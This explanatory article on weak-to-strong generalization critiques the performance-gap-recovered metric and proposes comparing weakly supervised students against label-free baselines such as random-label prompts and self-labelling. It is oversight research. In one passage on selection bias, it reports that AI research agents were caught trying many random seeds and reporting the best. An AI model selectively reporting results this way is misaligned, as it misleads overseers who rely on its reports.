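# Control baselines for weak supervision: separating what a supervisor adds from what a strong model already knows

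## What is being measured when a weak model trains a strong one?

When researchers train a capable AI model (the strong student) on answers from a less capable one (the weak supervisor), the student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. This finding is called weak-to-strong generalization. It matters for AI oversight because humans may one day have to supervise systems whose work they cannot check. But the student may already have been able to do much of the task, in which case its high score is poor evidence that the supervisor's answers helped. Control baselines are comparison runs that separate what the supervisor's answers added from what the student could already do.

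### Base models, prompts and fine-tuning

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the network predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further on instructions and conversations, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, human raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Developers then train the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

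Prompting and fine-tuning are two common ways to get a model to do a particular task. In prompting, the user writes the task into the input, with no worked examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot), and the model's parameters stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with a label, which is the answer the model should give.

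Elicitation gets a model to use a capability it already has, while teaching gives it one it lacked. Either can produce a large jump in accuracy, so the jump alone does not show which one occurred. A capability is latent if the model has it after pretraining but does not show it under a given prompt or test. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a zero-shot score cannot separate the two cases, since a model with a latent capability and a model without it can start from the same score.

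One of their illustrations is the question "What is 2 + 2?" Sensible continuations include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A single labelled example may be enough to show which sort of answer the user wants. The model learns no arithmetic from that example, yet its measured accuracy could rise sharply. They make the same point in terms of information. If a learner is choosing among m equally likely rules for a task, and one example fits only one of them, the learner's uncertainty falls from log m bits to zero. With 1,024 rules, that is a fall of ten bits, even though the example's yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most one bit. This is a toy model, but it explains why a little fine-tuning can improve accuracy a lot when the model already has the capability.

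Some experiments suggest that the strong model often already has the capability being trained. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A hundred parameters seem too few to encode a whole new skill, but they could plausibly be enough to bring out one the model already has.

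### A small model in place of a human

RLHF works when the raters can tell good output from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, its reviewers may be unable to judge whether the code is safe to run. Nobody can study that situation directly, because the superhuman model does not exist yet and there would be no answer key for scoring it on tasks that people cannot evaluate.

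Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way around this while at OpenAI. They moved the whole arrangement down a level, with a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system, on tasks where the researchers hold the true labels (labels taken as correct for the experiment). Any pair of models will do, and the work needs no human raters, so results come quickly. The experiment has three steps:

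1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, then have it label a fresh set of examples. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and used its predictions on the other half as the weak labels. These were probabilities, such as 0.8 that an answer is correct.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
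3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when it applies everything it has to the task.

The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak supervisor score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and a student that matches the ceiling scores 1. The ratio stops making sense when the supervisor beats the ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes. When the two are close, the denominator is small, so small changes in accuracy can shift the ratio a lot.

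### What plain fine-tuning recovered

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. In the plain version of the experiment, they fine-tuned the student on the weak labels with no additional techniques. PGR was positive for nearly all student and supervisor sizes, but its value depended heavily on the task.

Results were best on 22 language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, all converted to two-way questions on which guessing scores 50%. PGR was above 20% even when very weak supervisors trained much larger students, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. Overall, GPT-4 fine-tuned on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. That figure is a little high for the hardest pairing, the smallest supervisor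 with the largest student, where the median PGR was about 25% before an added training term (the confidence loss) raised it to nearly 80%.

Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the models had to give the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. In reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two candidate ChatGPT replies a human had preferred, students recovered only roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align models, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman systems.

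The basic effect has held up. EleutherAI, an open research group, used the openly available Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, also openly available, and found positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure. On four others, every model was already nearly perfect. EleutherAI's standard recipe included a version of the confidence term, so this was not quite the plain experiment. People also still optimize for PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a contest on chat preference data in which two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods, and a team of Claude agents reached 0.97.

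It is not obvious that a student should beat its supervisor. Training rewards agreement with the weak labels, including their mistakes, so with unlimited data the student should become a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of zero. In EleutherAI's Bayesian interpretation, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed labelling than for the true task, but the student starts with a strong prior in favour of the true task that limited training does not overturn.

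Two further tests by Burns and colleagues fit this reading. In one, they wrote the supervisor's label into each prompt, which made copying trivial, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. In the other, they trained a simple classifier on features taken from a model, and replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, which a student cannot predict and therefore cannot copy. This student scored well above the accuracy of its labels. So the labels do matter in at least one respect, because supervisors of equal accuracy can produce very different students depending on how easy their errors are to imitate.

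### Where the zero point sits

PGR counts upward from the weak supervisor's score. The student's own score before training appears nowhere in the formula. Take the supervisor at 60%, the ceiling at 80% and the trained student at 70%, and vary only where the student began:

| Student before weak labels | Student after | Change | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | +20 points | 0.5 |
| 70% | 70% | none | 0.5 |
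| 75% | 70% | −5 points | 0.5 |

The student that learned the task from scratch, the one that gained nothing and the one that training made worse all have the same PGR. The last row has a real example in an appendix on chess, where Burns and colleagues report that some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Those models had seen many chess games in pretraining, and fine-tuning with a poor supervisor removed some of the benefit.

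Leaving out the student's starting score can also understate what the supervisor adds. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports averages from 180 training runs over 15 language tasks. The students started at 75.1%. The supervisors scored 4.1 points above that, the trained students 7.4 above and the ceiling 11.2 above. PGR on those averages is 3.3 out of 7.1, or about 0.46. Measured from their own starting point, the students covered 7.4 of 11.2 points, or about two thirds of the distance to the ceiling. Because they started below their supervisors, a head start cannot explain a PGR above zero here.

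It is harder to say what those 7.4 points consist of. Some may come from learning the answer format, since Donoway and colleagues describe how a model picks up the expected layout early in training and quickly improves without gaining any new capability. Goel and colleagues tried to divide the result by comparing which questions each model answered correctly. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, which they attribute to elicitation. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. I would be cautious about the second attribution.

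Guessing at random on questions with two possible answers would score slightly above 42.2%. A second copy of the ceiling model, trained with a different random seed, would also get some of those questions right.

### The premise and the open question

Burns and colleagues start from the premise that the strong model has latent capability, so a critic who says the student already knew the task is agreeing with them. They argue that a model able to write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, and that researchers therefore "simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows". They also ran prompting comparisons to check whether elicitation was easy on their tasks.

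"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges a related weakness, which it calls pretraining leakage. Human-written text contains many questions like the ones in the paper's language datasets, so the students had probably seen close relatives of the test material. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. As a partial answer, the paper reports an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the students were simple classifiers built on DINO models, which learn from pictures without category labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, one student scored 60.7%, and that student's ceiling was 63.7%, for a PGR of about 0.58. A DINO model has no category names and takes no written prompt, so the weak labels were necessary here, even if they mostly attached names to distinctions the model could already draw.

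The best evidence for the premise comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained pretraining snapshots of two open models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, on a weak supervisor's labels for judging whether replies were helpful or harmless. Students built on the earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and the improvement then levelled off. Since the supervisor stayed the same, the difference must come from the student's pretraining.

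That experiment varied the pretraining and held the labels fixed. Measuring how much the elicitation depends on the labels requires keeping the strong model fixed and removing the label information. A low zero-shot score can't replace that test. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama2-70b did far worse on mathematics problems with a zero-shot prompt than with a weaker model's examples, and interprets this as a sign of unrealized capability. That interpretation may well be right, but the comparison doesn't show whether the examples helped because their answers were informative or because they showed the model what a worked solution looks like. A better prompt with no answers in it might have produced the same improvement.

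If a good prompt gets the student as far as the weak labels do, we learn little from the experiment about how good human supervision of a stronger system would need to be. Some researchers have started to report other reference points. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) reports PGR alongside a ratio that compares the student with the same strong model fine-tuned on a limited set of true labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, includes a carefully optimized zero-shot prompt among its baselines. Net recovery goes further by moving the zero point from the weak supervisor's score to the best score the strong model can reach without any information about which answers are correct.

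## Which comparison isolates the supervisor's contribution?

Training on weak labels can improve a student model for several reasons. Suppose the labels mark film reviews as "positive" or "negative". The student sees what the reviews look like, learns to answer with one of two words, and gets a rough idea of how often each word applies. It can also work out that the task is about sentiment rather than, for example, whether the film is a comedy. Finally, the labels show it which reviews are positive. A supervisor that could not judge sentiment at all could have provided most of these benefits.

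A control is a second run that leaves out one component and keeps the others, so that a difference in score is evidence of that component's effect. A zero-shot prompt is a poor control for a fine-tuned student because it leaves out nearly all the components.

### What a labelled training set supplies

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguished four features of few-shot prompts and tested the effect of removing each one. Drawing the labels at random removed the correct pairing of inputs and labels. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences removed the kind of text the inputs are, and using random English words as labels removed the set of possible labels. Prompts with only inputs, or only labels, removed the layout in which a label follows each input. Random labels reduced accuracy surprisingly little on most of the tasks, which is why the random-label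 control matters so much for weak supervision.

Random labels can also change the class balance. If 90% of the examples in a dataset are negative, labels drawn evenly from the two classes make the prompt look half positive. Any fall in accuracy then combines the effects of losing correct answers and misrepresenting how common each class is. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) offers this as a partial explanation of its results on unbalanced datasets. When the prompts had balanced examples, the effect of correct labels shrank but did not disappear. Shuffling the labels among the inputs avoids the problem because it leaves the class counts unchanged. Burns and colleagues roughly balanced the classes in their language datasets, so the choice between random and shuffled labels should matter less there.

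The labels also indicate which concept the user wants, largely through their names. A model given "positive" and "negative" can guess the task even if every pairing is random. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) compares random labels with a prompt that keeps the correct pairings but replaces the names with arbitrary numbers or letters. Random labels only let the model recognize a familiar task and apply what it learned in pretraining, whereas arbitrary symbols require it to learn the rule from the pairs.

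The table shows what the usual controls keep. The last two rows are the runs that the controls help to interpret.

| Run | Output format | Examples of inputs | Class balance | Which concept is wanted | Which answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Described in words | No | No | Described in words | No |
| Few-shot prompt, random labels | Yes | Yes | Only if drawn at the true rates | From label names and instructions | No |
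| Training on shuffled labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | From label names, if the model sees them | No |
| Training on self-generated labels | Yes | Yes | The model's own estimate | From a prompt, or the model's guess | Only what the model already knows |
| Linear probe on true labels | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on weak labels | Yes | Yes | The supervisor's estimate | Yes | Partly |
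| Training on true labels (the ceiling) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the other comparisons, the probe uses the right answers, so it is not a label-free baseline. It leaves the model's own parameters unchanged, so a high score suggests that the frozen model already represents the distinction. Researchers can also fit a probe without labels, and that version qualifies as a baseline.

On a question with two possible answers, labels that are always wrong carry as much information as labels that are always right, because a model could reverse them. Even random labels are uninformative only on average. If 16 labels are drawn at random on a balanced two-way task, at least 11 will be right about one time in ten, so one draw is not enough. Min and colleagues used 16 examples by default and repeated most experiments with five random seeds.

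A random-label run can also do worse than a run with no labels. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) compared self-labelled, random-label and true-label prompts. On tasks with very many classes, adding more randomly labelled examples lowered accuracy, while adding more examples of the other two kinds raised it. Training for long enough on shuffled labels should likewise push a student towards guessing. Beating a model damaged by noise is weak evidence that the supervisor helped, so a student needs to beat the best label-free run as well as the shuffled one.

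### Net recovery

Net recovery takes that best run as its zero point:

Net recovery = (student score − best label-free baseline) / (ceiling − best label-free baseline)

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60% on a test, a strong student trained on its labels scores 82%, and the ceiling is 85%. PGR is 22/25, or 0.88, which looks like near-complete success. Without the supervisor, the same strong model scores 70% with a zero-shot prompt, 76% with a few-shot prompt whose labels are random, and 80% after fine-tuning on labels it generated itself.

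| Zero point | Score | Student's gain | Gain available | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (this is PGR) | 60 | 22 | 25 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 70 | 12 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Few-shot prompt, random labels | 76 | 6 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Self-labelling | 80 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |

Net recovery is 0.40, measured against self-labelling, the best of the three baselines. The student beat its supervisor by 22 points, but 20 of those were available without the supervisor's labels. If the student had scored 79%, PGR would still have been high, at 0.76, but net recovery would have been −0.20, meaning that self-labelling would have worked better than using the supervisor's labels.

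Readers can often work this out from published results, because a baseline has a PGR too. Self-labelling in the example has a PGR of 20/25, or 0.80, and

Net recovery = (student's PGR − baseline's PGR) / (1 − baseline's PGR)

which gives 0.08/0.20, again 0.40. A paper that reports PGR for its baselines as well as for its method therefore contains everything the calculation needs.

The comparison uses the best baseline, rather than an average or the simplest one, because a single label-free method that reaches 80% is enough to show that 80% did not require the labels. Net recovery is therefore always provisional, because nobody can be sure of having found the best label-free method. As long as the student is below the ceiling, a better one would lower the figure.

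### Earlier ratios with an unsupervised zero point

The idea of starting from the strong model's own score is about as old as PGR. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were studying a neighbouring problem, which is whether a model trained on easy questions can answer hard ones that people struggle to label. They defined the supervision gap recovered, or SGR, as

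SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Easy" is the score after training on easy questions, "Hard" is the score after training on hard ones, and "Unsupervised" is the score with a zero-shot prompt. Training here includes putting worked examples in the prompt. The unsupervised score is the zero point. Hase and colleagues contrasted this with Burns and colleagues' use of a weaker model, and argued that the choice matters when an unsupervised strong model greatly outperforms a supervised weak one, as they found in their own experiments.

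SGR was usually between 70% and 100% in tests that included college science questions and school mathematics, with Llama-2-70b as the main model. It fell as the difficulty gap between the prompt questions and the test questions grew. On college-level questions, SGR was 74% with prompts made of 8th-grade science questions and 57% with prompts made of 3rd-grade questions.

SGR differs from net recovery in two ways. The easy questions came with correct labels, so SGR measures the effect of a supervisor who is right about a limited range of questions rather than one who makes mistakes throughout. The only baseline is a zero-shot prompt, so anything the model gains from seeing the answer format counts as supervision. Hase and colleagues checked for this by prompting with trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples, so they concluded that their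 models were not just learning the format. This is reasonable evidence that format doesn't explain the whole gain, but it doesn't show how many of the recovered points came from format.

An earlier ratio does bring in random labels. The ground-truth label effect ratio, from *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, is

(true labels − random labels) / (true labels − zero-shot)

where each term is the accuracy of a prompt. If a few-shot prompt with true labels scored 85% in the invented example, the ratio would be 9/15, or 0.60. Three fifths of what the labelled examples add over a zero-shot prompt would then depend on the labels being right. The ratio says nothing about a weak supervisor, since it has no term for one, but it splits the value of labelled examples in the way that a control should. One drawback is that the published version replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This hides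 the cases where random labels beat true ones, or where they do worse than no examples.

### Small gaps and noisy scores

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives an example of how a gap ratio magnifies measurement error. Over three random seeds, a student's accuracy was 0.775 ± 0.009, and its PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042. The supervisor and the ceiling were about 21 points apart, so dividing by the gap made the error nearly five times larger. Net recovery magnifies the error more, because a good baseline is closer to the ceiling than the supervisor is. With a five-point gap, the same error in accuracy would become ± 0.18.

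That calculation treats the student's score as the only uncertain one. The baseline and the ceiling are measurements too. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of net recovery is approximately

√(s² + N²c² + (1 − N)²b²) / gap

where s, c and b are the standard errors of the student, ceiling and baseline, N is net recovery, and the gap is the ceiling minus the baseline. In the invented example, let each score have a standard error of one point, which is about what a test of 1,500 questions gives. The standard error is then 0.05 for PGR and 0.25 for net recovery. A 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.08 to 0.88, so the experiment can't even establish that the labels helped. The formula is itself unreliable when the gap is only a few times larger than its own error. When the baseline matches or beats the ceiling, the sensible course is the one that *Improving Weak-to-Strong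 Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* follows for PGR, which is to leave the entry blank.

Choosing the baseline with the highest measured score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose five label-free methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a test measures each with an independent standard error of one point. The highest of the five scores will average about 81.2%, and using it as the zero point cuts net recovery from 0.40 to about 0.2. In practice the bias would usually be smaller, because the methods answer the same questions and their errors are partly correlated. The opposite bias arises when researchers try many versions of the student and report the best, as Wen and colleagues caught their AI agents doing with random seeds. Choosing on one set of questions and reporting scores on another corrects both biases. Choosing a baseline with an answer key uses some information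 about correctness, but picking one of five methods uses very little.

Mismeasuring the ceiling can also distort net recovery. If the researchers in the example had measured the ceiling at 83% instead of 85%, net recovery would have been 0.67. At 90%, it would have been 0.20. A ceiling can be too low because the model was trained on too few true labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned models on a broad multiple-choice exam and found that 256 or even 1,024 true labels did not reliably draw out what Llama-3-8B knew, while the same numbers drew out most of what the larger Llama-3-70B knew. A study that trained both ceilings on 1,000 labels would therefore set the smaller model's ceiling too low and overstate its net recovery.

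A model trained on weak labels can also beat the "ceiling" set by a model trained on true labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which trains reward models on weak labels, the best method beat the true-label model on familiar data by an average of only 0.11 points. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows how this can happen in theory. Some learning methods pull every prediction towards zero, and the errors in weak labels can partly cancel that distortion.

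*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports the distance to the ceiling in points, which remains meaningful when a ratio does not. On unfamiliar data, its best method fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on true labels from the new domain. The paper splits such gaps into two parts: the shortfall of a model trained on true labels from the old domain, and the further loss from replacing those labels with weak ones. Without that split, researchers could blame the supervisor for a loss caused by the change of domain.

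### Matching the runs

A baseline isolates the effect of the labels only if the rest of the procedure is the same, and it is easy to let the prompts differ. Mallen and Belrose found that placing two worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 70% to 75% at one small labelling budget, and that the quality of those examples' labels made little difference. If the student had that prompt and the baseline did not, the five-point gain would be wrongly credited to the supervisor. That gain is larger than the margin between the student and self-labelling in the invented example.

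If the student gets extra training, the models it is compared with need it too. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on the text of the candidate replies, without the human preferences, before training them on weak labels. This helped the student, but it also helped models trained on true labels, so they calculated performance gap recovered (PGR) against a ceiling model given the same step. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The step uses no preference labels, so the label-free baseline would also need it for net recovery.

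An experiment on a different subject shows what tight matching looks like. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, asked whether coding skill could pass from one model to another through answers that had nothing to do with code. A teacher model with extra coding training picked one of two ordinary words in response to each of 5,664 prompts. They trained a student on those choices, starting from the same base model as the teacher. It scored 51.2% on a coding test. They then trained other students on the same prompts with the same budget and changed only the words:

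| Words in the training data | Coding score |
|---|---|
| The teacher's choices | 51.2% |
| The teacher's choices, shuffled across prompts | 46.2% |
| The base model's own choices | 46.7% |
| Random choices at the teacher's overall rate | 45.1% |
| Shuffled, with word counts and prompt difficulty also matched | 45.9% |

The students in the lower four rows had as much practice as the student in the first row, so practice can't explain the first student's lead. The lower four lacked the link between each prompt and the teacher's answer to it. The random-choice run used a single seed, so it is only a rough check.

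Complicated methods need this control most. One procedure that Wen and colleagues' agents discovered reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences. The human-tuned methods reached at most 0.23, and one of them was based on self-labelling, so net recovery above self-labelling is at least 0.91. That shouldn't all be credited to the weak supervisor, because the procedure also fits a probe without labels and rewards the model for giving consistent answers when the two replies swap places. Comparing the procedure with an older method measures the combined effect of the new method and the weak labels. Rerunning the whole procedure with the weak labels shuffled would show how much the labels contributed.

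The conditions being compared should also match in number of examples and tuning effort. Hase and colleagues limited their fine-tuned models and probes to 160 training examples because hard questions were scarce and they wanted the easy and hard runs to have equal amounts of data. If researchers spend a week tuning a student, they should put similar effort into the prompt they compare it with.

Researchers should run the baseline with as many seeds as the student and compare the two question by question. For the two-point lead over self-labelling on a test of 1,500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points if researchers treat the scores as independent. It falls to about 0.8 points if they pair the answers and find that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues resampled both seeds and test problems, and let the control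 vary along with the student. Their 5.3-point advantage over the strictest control had a 95% interval from 1.2 to 9.6 points. When they later repeated the comparison with five newly trained teachers and new prompts, the average advantage was 4.8 points.

### Why subtraction is not a full causal account

Even with perfect measurements, the supervisor's contribution would be hard to isolate, because the effects of labels and latent ability do not simply add up. A model might score 50% by default and 80% after either a good prompt or a set of weak labels, with no further gain from having both. Removing either one would then leave the score at 80%, while removing both would lower it to 50%. Net recovery would be zero in this case, which means that the labels were unnecessary, even though they raised the score by 30 points on their own.

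Removing one component at a time can also overcount the gain. If the model needs both the prompt and the labels to get from 50% to 80%, removing either one loses all 30 points, so the two losses add up to 60 points, twice the actual gain.

A positive net recovery can mean either that the student learned something from the labels or that the labels elicited an ability it already had but no baseline had elicited. Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by measuring how many bits of task information a model absorbs in training.

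The value of a supervisor also depends on which student learns from it. Li and Cai prove this for students that learn by linear methods. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The student filters out mistakes it cannot represent and copies the ones it can. Net recovery therefore applies only to a specific supervisor and student, and the same labels could help another model more or less.

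Li and Cai also construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors' answers and trained students' answers, but different true labels. A student trained on a particular supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal which situation holds, although a modest number of true labels can. Researchers can therefore measure a supervisor's contribution only where they have some true labels.

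## How much do prompts and random labels recover?

The easiest label-free baseline to run is a prompt. Burns and colleagues compared zero-shot prompting, 5-shot prompting (with five worked examples) and fine-tuning with each model on seven of their language tasks. The worked examples and the fine-tuning data all had true labels.

Both kinds of prompt did poorly at most model sizes and improved sharply among the larger models. For the largest, 5-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Burns and colleagues took this to mean that the knowledge these models need for the tasks is fairly easy to elicit. The results also make prompting a much tougher baseline for a large student, such as one the size of GPT-4, than for a small one, which can beat its prompt just by learning how to answer.

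Burns and colleagues then put the weak supervisor's labels into the 5-shot prompt. Accuracy was lower than with true labels, and it rose with better supervisors. Small students did badly with this method, but for the largest it matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the added confidence term still generally did better.

The drop from true labels to weak ones shows that the labels in the prompt had some effect. It doesn't show that the weak labels helped, because the comparison did not include random labels, and five of those might have done just as well. Weak labels could be worse than random ones if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the student picks up.

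Burns and colleagues also conjectured that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, since a prompt should work especially well when it sets up a kind of text the model has seen before. They left testing this to later work. If they are right, prompts will do less well on the superhuman tasks the experiment is meant to stand in for. That is a good reason to look for less familiar tasks, but the familiar ones still need the baseline, since a student that could already answer the questions didn't need the supervisor's labels, wherever its knowledge came from.

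### Why random labels can help

Base models often respond badly to zero-shot prompts. Worked examples show the task more clearly, but they normally include correct answers, which a label-free baseline may not use. Replacing those answers with random labels avoids this problem. Min and colleagues, whose controls are described in the previous section, tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets. They obtained the models' answers in two ways. The "direct" method picks the label that is most probable given the text, and the "channel" method picks the label that makes the text most probable.

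Replacing the true labels in a prompt with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Other changes lowered it more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and swapping the label names for random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Prompts with only the texts or only the labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples.

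Their explanation is that the model learned in pretraining to associate a glowing review with the word "positive". The examples only have to identify the task, and even a glowing review marked "negative" does that. Min and colleagues conclude that the zero-shot level is "significantly higher than previously thought", because anyone with unlabelled inputs can attach random labels to them and get close to few-shot performance.

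Some of the losses are small because random labels can't much lower the score of a model that already performs near chance. With the direct method, several of the models barely beat guessing on many datasets, even with true labels in the prompt. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give those results less weight. They also report that some drops are larger than the averages, including one of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

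### When random labels hurt

Later work found that the labels matter more than those averages suggest. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reran the comparison on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line to accuracy against the share of correct labels in the prompt. With the direct method, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. Random labels on a two-way task are wrong half the time, so that slope implies a loss of about 15 points, far more than the average loss Min and colleagues found.

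The slope ranged from slightly below zero to above 0.8 across datasets. At the extreme, GPT-J's accuracy on a hate speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between prompts with all labels right and prompts with all labels wrong, though class imbalance in that dataset probably explains some of the difference. Labels mattered less when the prompt described the task in more detail, which fits the idea that labels work partly by identifying the task.

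The small gap that Min and colleagues found between random and true labels holds mainly for small models and short prompts. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* tested three model families at different sizes and with different numbers of examples. With only eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing. As models grew and prompts got longer, the true-label score rose while the random-label score stayed roughly flat.

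*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) considers possible reasons for the disagreement. Min and colleagues used 16 examples by default, and the harm from random labels grows with the number of examples. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and performance on some of their tasks may have been close to guessing. They also measured whether the model's top answer was right, but not how much probability the model gave it. Kossen and colleagues measured that probability on nine tasks, for every number of examples that fitted into the prompt. Their largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, did worse with random labels on all nine. Accuracy changed less, although it fell to near guessing for some LLaMa models.

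Researchers have to tune the number of randomly labeled examples. A few make the task clear, but a hundred may pull the model towards answering at random. Comparing 100 randomly labeled examples with 100 correctly labeled ones is the right way to measure what correct labels do at that prompt length, but the random-label prompt would be a poor label-free baseline. For net recovery, the sensible baseline uses the number of examples at which random labels work best, which may be two or four.

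Kossen and colleagues also built a task whose answers models could not have learned in pretraining. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models who had written each one. Given correctly labelled examples, LLaMa-2 models did significantly better than guessing, so the labels in a prompt can carry new information. Random labels should recover nothing on a task like this.

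### Random labels measured against true ones

The most useful numbers for weak supervision come from a dispute over a method that uses no outside labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a base model label a whole dataset by searching for labels that are consistent and predict one another well. The result matched training on true labels on two of three standard benchmarks. Zero-shot prompting was often no better than guessing on all three.

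That is a large improvement over the baseline, but the search begins by putting random labels on a handful of examples, typically eight. Wen and colleagues observed that with no such examples the model lacks the context to understand the task and performs near chance. This raises the question of how far the random examples would get by themselves. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues answered it in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, using the same datasets:

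- GSM8K, where the model judges whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. The model was Llama 3.1 8B.
- Alpaca, where it judges which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. The model was Llama 3.1 70B.
- TruthfulQA, where it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, again with the 70B model.

All the models were base models. For each test question, the researchers drew examples from the training set, marked half of them "True" and half "False" without looking at the answers, and put them in the prompt. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False". Drawing each label independently, instead of forcing an even split, gave similar results.

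With two such examples, the prompts recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a long prompt of correctly labelled examples. The ground-truth label effect ratio from the previous section is one minus this share, so it ranges from 0.07 to 0.47 on these datasets. This ratio is the fraction of the accuracy gain from labelled examples that came from the labels being correct.

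Random labels came closer to matching true labels on Alpaca than on GSM8K. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of few-shot prompting with true labels. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61% with four examples, while accuracy with true labels kept rising, to about 68% with 16. The four random labels added about 10 points, so zero-shot accuracy must have been about 51%, on a test where guessing gets 50%. Random labels therefore recovered roughly 10 of the 17 points gained with true labels.

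The share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the baseline. If a weakly supervised student scored 64% on GSM8K, it would have recovered 13 of 17 points (76%) measured from the zero-shot prompt, but 3 of 7 (43%) measured from the random-label prompt. On Alpaca, the second calculation is hardly worth doing, because a one-point gap is smaller than the error in most experiments.

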